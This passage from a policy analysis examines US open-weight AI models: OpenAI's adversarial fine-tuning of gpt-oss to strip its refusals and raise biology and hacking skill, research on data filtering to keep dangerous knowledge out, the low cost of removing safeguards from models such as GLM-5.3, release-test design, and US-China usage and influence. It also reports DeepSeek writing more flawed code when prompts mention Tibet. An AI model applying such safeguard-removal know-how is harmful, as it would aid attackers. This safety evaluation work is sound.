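Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and his colleagues considered an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a model this good from scratch. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to do what such an attacker might. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to refuse almost nothing, without hurting its general ability. They also trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

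They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
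| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better than all three |
| Professional hacking contests | Slightly worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on a network | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

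The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It barely changed the hacking scores, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon, which more practice at hacking did not fix. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability beyond what open models already offered, but not a significant amount. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group agreed that the model stayed below High, and the company published it.

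The researchers gave the harmful training only to gpt-oss, not to the Chinese models they compared it with. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the Chinese models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. This makes the marginal-risk conclusion safer, but it does not show how dangerous gpt-oss was in itself. A real attacker might have achieved more than the researchers did, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple and most of their test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The margin in biology was also thin. In automated tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3. OpenAI had already begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July.

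#### What outside reviewers said

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI showed a draft of the study and unpublished details of the method to outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session with them. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they called highly urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing lab procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

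OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. It did not rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It kept a lab-procedures test in its danger thresholds, although a reviewer wanted it removed. The third and most interesting recommendation was to measure how far an open model could fill the gaps left when closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would show little. That is true of those questions, but a weaker model that never refuses might still be useful alongside a stronger one that sometimes does.

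Outsiders commented on OpenAI's method and SecureBio ran some of the tests, but none of them could stop the release. Özcan and colleagues are therefore only partly right to complain that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight.

Their other complaint, that the baseline moves, applies well to gpt-oss. SecureBio found the trained gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1, which was then the most capable open model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working on the release. OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss, which made the release look less significant than it would have a few weeks earlier.

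Wallace and his colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Suppose a rule lets each new model exceed the best existing open model by a fixed amount:

ability after n releases = starting ability + n × permitted increase

A release test needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models, because small permitted increases add up. If open models start at 60 on some scale, danger begins at 75, and each release may score up to 3 points higher than existing open models, the fifth release can reach 75 while passing the same test as the first four.

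### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could also try to make an open model that never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI classifier then selected which of them to remove from part of the data. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

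The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests and much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, which the researchers used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The effect largely held through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

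O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get. The harmless research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied by a user or a search tool, although someone with a search tool could probably find the information without the model. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood further training and supplied documents at the same time. Filtering also seems to do little about harmful behavior, such as toxic language or willingness to help with a bad request. The researchers suspect this is because such behavior does not depend on precise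 facts.

Whether filtering can limit hacking is also an open question, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with that needed to defend it. So the most promising safeguard for open models has its best evidence in biology, while the government's June 2026 threshold covers only hacking.

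Filtering has had mixed results in biology too. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and that developers disclose too little for precise comparisons.

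#### Results from 2026

Research in 2026 has found ways to make the missing knowledge harder, but not impossible, to restore. In January, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering training data with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed up to 13 times as much text to restore knowledge lost through filtering as to undo unlearning. Filtering's advantage grew with model size.

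*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers left viral proteins out of the original training, then trained the models on the missing data. This restored almost all of the lost ability, and it took more computing power in larger models. In the January experiments, however, restoring lost knowledge took a smaller share of the computing used for the original training as models grew. A large developer could therefore spend far more on a model without making its safeguards proportionately harder to undo.

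The most encouraging result is from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026). Using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to do badly on the subject. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse on the material they wanted to keep.

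All these models are far smaller than gpt-oss, which has 117 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the methods would work as well in an open model near the frontier.

### What it costs to remove safeguards

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in November 2026 that someone could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the Chinese open model that is strong at hacking, for "a few thousand dollars in compute". This round figure leaves out the cost of skilled people, but it is still hundreds of times less than the budget OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker.

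OpenAI's budget had to cover teaching the model new skills as well as removing its safeguards, while the committees' estimate covers only removing them. An attacker who wants to use GLM-5.3 for hacking only has to remove the safeguards, because the model already has the skills.

Once one person removes an open model's safeguards and shares the result, others can use it without repeating the work. Casper and colleagues write that people have already modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and many of these are free to download. Most criminals can therefore get a model without refusals at almost no cost. A release test should give a developer no credit for training its model to refuse, but it could give some credit for knowledge the model lacks, depending on how much it would cost to restore that knowledge.

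### What a release test could certify

If testers manage to produce a dangerous version of a model, they know that an attacker could too. A pass is weaker evidence. It shows only that one team, with a certain budget and the methods of the day, did not get there. O'Brien and his colleagues describe such tests as giving only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Training methods and tools will also improve after publication. Testers would need to leave room for this:

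publish only if the highest tested ability + safety margin < danger level

Nobody has a reliable way to set the safety margin. It need not cover all future improvements, because a published model adds little danger once other open models match it, which now takes months. But if every developer had to pass the same test, nobody would publish those other models, and the margin would have to last much longer. Passing the test also doesn't rule out dangers that nobody tested for. For example, OpenAI left the ability to improve AI systems out of its tests of gpt-oss because it judged the model too far from a dangerous level.

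The developer is best placed to do the harmful training, since it knows the model and may have better methods than any outsider. But it also wants to publish the model, so CAISI could supervise that work and test the result together with weapons experts and nonprofits such as SecureBio. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar division of labor, in which AI safety institutes and specialists set the danger levels and governments enforce them. CAISI is not entirely neutral either, because the administration it belongs to wants American open models to win. Publishing the danger levels in advance would make it harder to relax them for a favored model.

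A full test on OpenAI's scale might be too expensive for a university. Testers could start with a cheap check and run the full test only on models that come near the danger level. A developer could also offer the model through an online interface for a few months before publishing the weights, a form of the graduated release that some safety advocates propose. The developer would then see how people tried to misuse the model while it could still decide to withhold the weights.

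A useful test of an open model would cover biology as well as hacking and examine a version modified by harmful training instead of the released one. If the model failed, the developer would keep the weights private. The August 2026 framework reportedly exempts American open models, so it doesn't provide for such testing. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, so for now a failed test could block a release only if the developer had agreed to that beforehand, as in the Manhattan Institute's safe-harbor proposal. CAISI could put published Chinese models through the same harmful training, which would give American developers a fairer baseline than OpenAI had.

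OpenAI published its method less than two weeks after the Action Plan, so the White House had a working example for a year before it exempted open models. The test's cost and imprecision justify limiting it to the few strongest American models, but not skipping it for them.

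## Whether American open models win users and influence

Officials accept the risks of open release partly because they expect American open models to win users from Chinese ones and bring the United States influence. By late 2026, Chinese open models led on most measures of use, but those measures have serious gaps. It is also unclear how much influence a country gains when foreigners use a model they can copy and alter.

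### Measures of use

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 percent of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent at their 2025 peaks, according to a study that the Manhattan Institute cites. By April 2026 Chinese labs' models handled more than 45 percent. In August, Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* put the Chinese share at close to 60 percent. In October the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

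The November 2026 report by two House committees also gives a figure of 60 percent for August, but that figure covers only requests from the United States and counts all open-weight models, most of which were Chinese.

OpenRouter suits developers who want to compare models and switch between them. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI and people who use the ChatGPT app, so the figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. They also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own servers. This omission matters more for judging which open models people use than for judging who leads in AI overall.

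A token count also weighs cheap bulk work the same as expensive work. Mozilla's estimates of open models' share of the world's AI work and revenue imply that open models earn roughly a twelfth as much per unit of work as closed ones. A country's models could therefore process most of the tokens but earn very little of the revenue.

The contest is closer in Hugging Face downloads. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads and American ones for 36.5 percent. But a download counts the same whether a student tries the model once or a company uses it to serve millions of customers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that no central source has complete data on how open models are used, because people can run them on any sufficiently powerful computer.

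The number of models adapted from an existing one is a closer measure of what developers build on. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Many of these adapted models probably have few users, so the count reflects developers' habits more than use.

A popular claim that 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese open models seems to be a distortion. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* attributes it to "some estimates". *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a brief from the venture capital firm a16z, applies the 80 percent only to developers who build with open-source tools. If a quarter of startups did so, for example, 20 percent of all startups would be using Chinese models.

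### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China tried to learn more than these totals show by questioning individual companies. They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April 2026, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. Over seven months they collected documents and written answers, received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, businesses and academics. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the resulting report on November 20.

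| Company | Chinese models | What the company used them for |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 customer support exchanges a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | The base for Composer 2, its own coding model |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Various tasks, with one model embedded in a larger system |

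Three companies are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, and two of them, Airbnb and Anysphere, were already known to use such models when the committees' inquiry began. The report calls its cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Even a heavy user of Chinese models may rely mainly on American ones. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it runs the few Chinese models it uses through American providers.

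IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Their use of Chinese models therefore would not show up in a Chinese lab's revenue.

The companies cited cost as a major reason for choosing Chinese models, and the report found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. Uren points out that this applies to models that companies use through an online interface, and that the report did not work out what running an open model privately costs. The comparison also takes the widest gap and says nothing about how many tokens a model needs to finish a job:

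cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

If a Chinese model costs a thirtieth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens and succeeds half as often, each finished task costs a fifth as much. A company may care as much about being able to alter the model as about this saving. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility".

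### American open models compared with Chinese ones

The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, part of a campaign for American open models, estimated in November 2025 that the United States and China each had about 20 labs releasing good open models. The American models tended to be smaller and have more restrictive licenses.

| Developer | Main open models | Position |
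|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025), Muse Glimmer (2026) | Led the field with Llama 3 in 2024, then lost ground when Llama 4 disappointed |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (2025) | Its first open language model since GPT-2, with a permissive license |
| Nvidia | Nemotron (2025 and 2026) | Small versions matched or beat Chinese models of the same size in 2025 |
| Google | Gemma (2025) | Regular releases of mostly small models |
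| Ai2, a nonprofit research institute | Olmo 3 (2025) | Fully open, but small |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (2026) | A startup's release |
| Reflection AI | Beam (2026) | A startup's release |

The best Chinese models were stronger than the best American open models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, found in August that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed Chinese ones on tests of coding, general ability and work as autonomous agents. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees consulted, the highest-ranked American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

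Restrictive licenses probably also drive users away from American models. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese releases and 29 percent of American ones carry one of two very permissive licenses. A company whose lawyers dislike an American model's license can choose a Chinese model even when the American one is good enough. American developers could loosen their licenses far more cheaply than they could train a better model.

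It is also becoming harder to say which country a model comes from. The Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models. Such a release would count as American in a list of new models, although its users would be relying on Chinese training.

### What the government has done

The government has done less to promote open models than its statements suggest. Ramaswamy and Perault, who want more support for open models, credit the National Science Foundation for partnering with Nvidia and Ai2 to fund models for science. Their other examples of federal support mostly concern open-source software, which agencies were already promoting before the Action Plan.

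The plan's proposals on computing power seem to have had little effect by November 2026. That month, the House chairmen were still urging the administration to give developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Stan reported in August that the White House science office still owed an AI plan. That same month, the office left open-weight AI off its list of critical technologies, which it says is not comprehensive.

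Congress had its own bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on September 6 that the legislation would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Unless both chambers pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The idea could survive the Democrats' victory in November, since Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House China committee, also wants the United States to lead in open models.

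Three people told Reuters in November that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Disclosure would make Chinese models less attractive by embarrassing some companies that use them, without banning anything, which suits an administration that dislikes regulation and was trying to stay on good terms with Beijing. Disclosure would also provide the first systematic information about the private use that OpenRouter and Hugging Face can't see. But a company that dropped a Chinese model to avoid publicity could switch to a closed American model as easily as to an open one.

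The clearest action so far is an order, made public in October, that removed the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The government had not consistently avoided Chinese models. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

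The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also want to keep these models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Their plan for an American alternative would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, government purchases and "lawful access to American frontier models for training". Such access would make some distillation legal, with the same benefit and danger as Hedlin's proposal to license it.

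### From use to influence

The House chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Evidence from the companies they investigated only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could switch away from most others almost immediately. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. By then it belonged to SpaceX, which has its own Grok models. The evidence better supports the chairmen's claim that altered and renamed models are hard to trace. The use of Kimi by Anysphere, Cursor's maker, became public only after an independent developer identified the model underneath Composer 2.

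A country can gain influence by controlling something others need. Publishing a model's weights gives up most of that control, while suppliers of chips and online services keep more of it.

| What the supplier can do after delivery | Open-weight model | Chips | Cloud service or closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the customer off | No | Rarely | Yes, at once |
| See how the customer uses it | No | Rarely | Largely |
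| Charge for continued use | Only through the license | No, but the customer will need new chips | Yes |
| Withhold the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Commerce Department's November rule against Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad relies on this kind of control. The department could not write a comparable rule for an American open model that Chinese companies had already downloaded.

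A developer of open models has some control over access to the next version. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that a country that can spread a resource can also ration it. Its examples of models built on Chinese ones include Rakuten AI 3.0, which is based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion, which is based on Qwen. Rakuten's model was Japan's largest when it came out, and the Japanese government paid part of its cost. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

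But the Japanese and Singaporean developers could keep the versions they have and look elsewhere for the next one. This limits what China could demand from them:

most a supplier can demand = cost of switching + loss from using the next-best model

If switching models would cost a company $200,000 and the next-best model would be worth $300,000 less to it, its current supplier cannot get more than $500,000 from it in money or favors. A good American open model reduces the loss from switching. American open models could therefore reduce China's influence even if they gave Washington hardly any, which may be the best argument for promoting them. However, a good French open model would have the same effect, and so would a cheap enough closed model.

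Influence can also come through what a model has learned. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when testers ran downloaded copies. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. A company using such a model to sort support requests might never notice these tendencies. American open models presumably spread American assumptions in the same way. Users can change a model's tendencies and assumptions with further training, but they have to know what to look for.

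On soft power, the ATOM Project points out that much of the research on training models to reason has used Qwen, a Chinese model. Meta's experience suggests that this advantage may not last, because developers can switch models quickly. In the fall of 2024, almost half of the new adapted language models on Hugging Face were based on Meta's Llama, then the leading American open model. By August 2025 only 15 percent were, and more than 40 percent were based on Qwen.

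*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes another possible advantage for China. Wide use of open models in China's factories and robots could produce specialized data that American companies can't easily copy. This would help China at home, but a foreign company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data back unless it chooses to.

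Krishnan's metric treats a token generated by an American open model much like one generated on an American chip, although the chip gives Washington more control. That control can also deter foreign customers, which was the risk in suspending Anthropic's models in June. Many governments and companies want open models because nobody can take them away.

### Whether American releases replace Chinese ones

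American open models have not visibly slowed the growth of Chinese ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, but by the following April the Chinese share on OpenRouter had risen well above its 2025 peaks. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and two months later Chinese models held the top three places. Chinese use might have grown even faster without these releases, and a stronger American model could do better. But so far the evidence does not suggest that publishing more American models of current quality will win many users back.

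The users of a new American open model can come from Chinese models, from closed American models or from people who had not used AI for the task. Only the first group reduces China's share. If 30 percent of the model's users would otherwise have chosen a Chinese one, a million users would mean 300,000 fewer for Chinese developers. Nobody has published an estimate of that percentage. DoorDash ran 25 Chinese model families at once, which suggests companies often add models without dropping others.

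Chinese models that lose American customers may also gain others. In November, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Indian company Sarvam was starting to sell access to Chinese models just as Cursor was thinking of dropping them.

An American open model can win market share from Chinese ones without making any dangerous ability less available. A business may use the American model instead of a Chinese one, but the Chinese weights remain online, and a criminal can use whichever model works better.

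### Adversaries' use of American open models

The best-known case of a rival state benefiting from an American open model is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, including some from the Chinese military's top research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into this tool for collecting and processing military intelligence. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so much on AI.

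There was no evidence that the tool, which had a small training set, changed what the Chinese military could do. The case shows that a rival can build on an American open model against the developer's wishes, but not that the rival benefits much from it.

Since then Chinese open models have overtaken American ones, so a Chinese military laboratory has little reason to start from Llama. The House committees have shifted their attention to Chinese models, and their report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the open model that came close to Mythos Preview in hacking tests. American companies still help Chinese labs in other ways. The committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labeling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling them training data.

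Openness has done the United States little harm so far, partly because American open models have had limited success. If the government's plans produce an American open model clearly better than Qwen or Kimi, Chinese military researchers will have a reason to return to American models, and Chinese companies will be able to build their next models on the new one. Any increase in foreign users that American officials cited would then include some of the rivals they were trying to beat.
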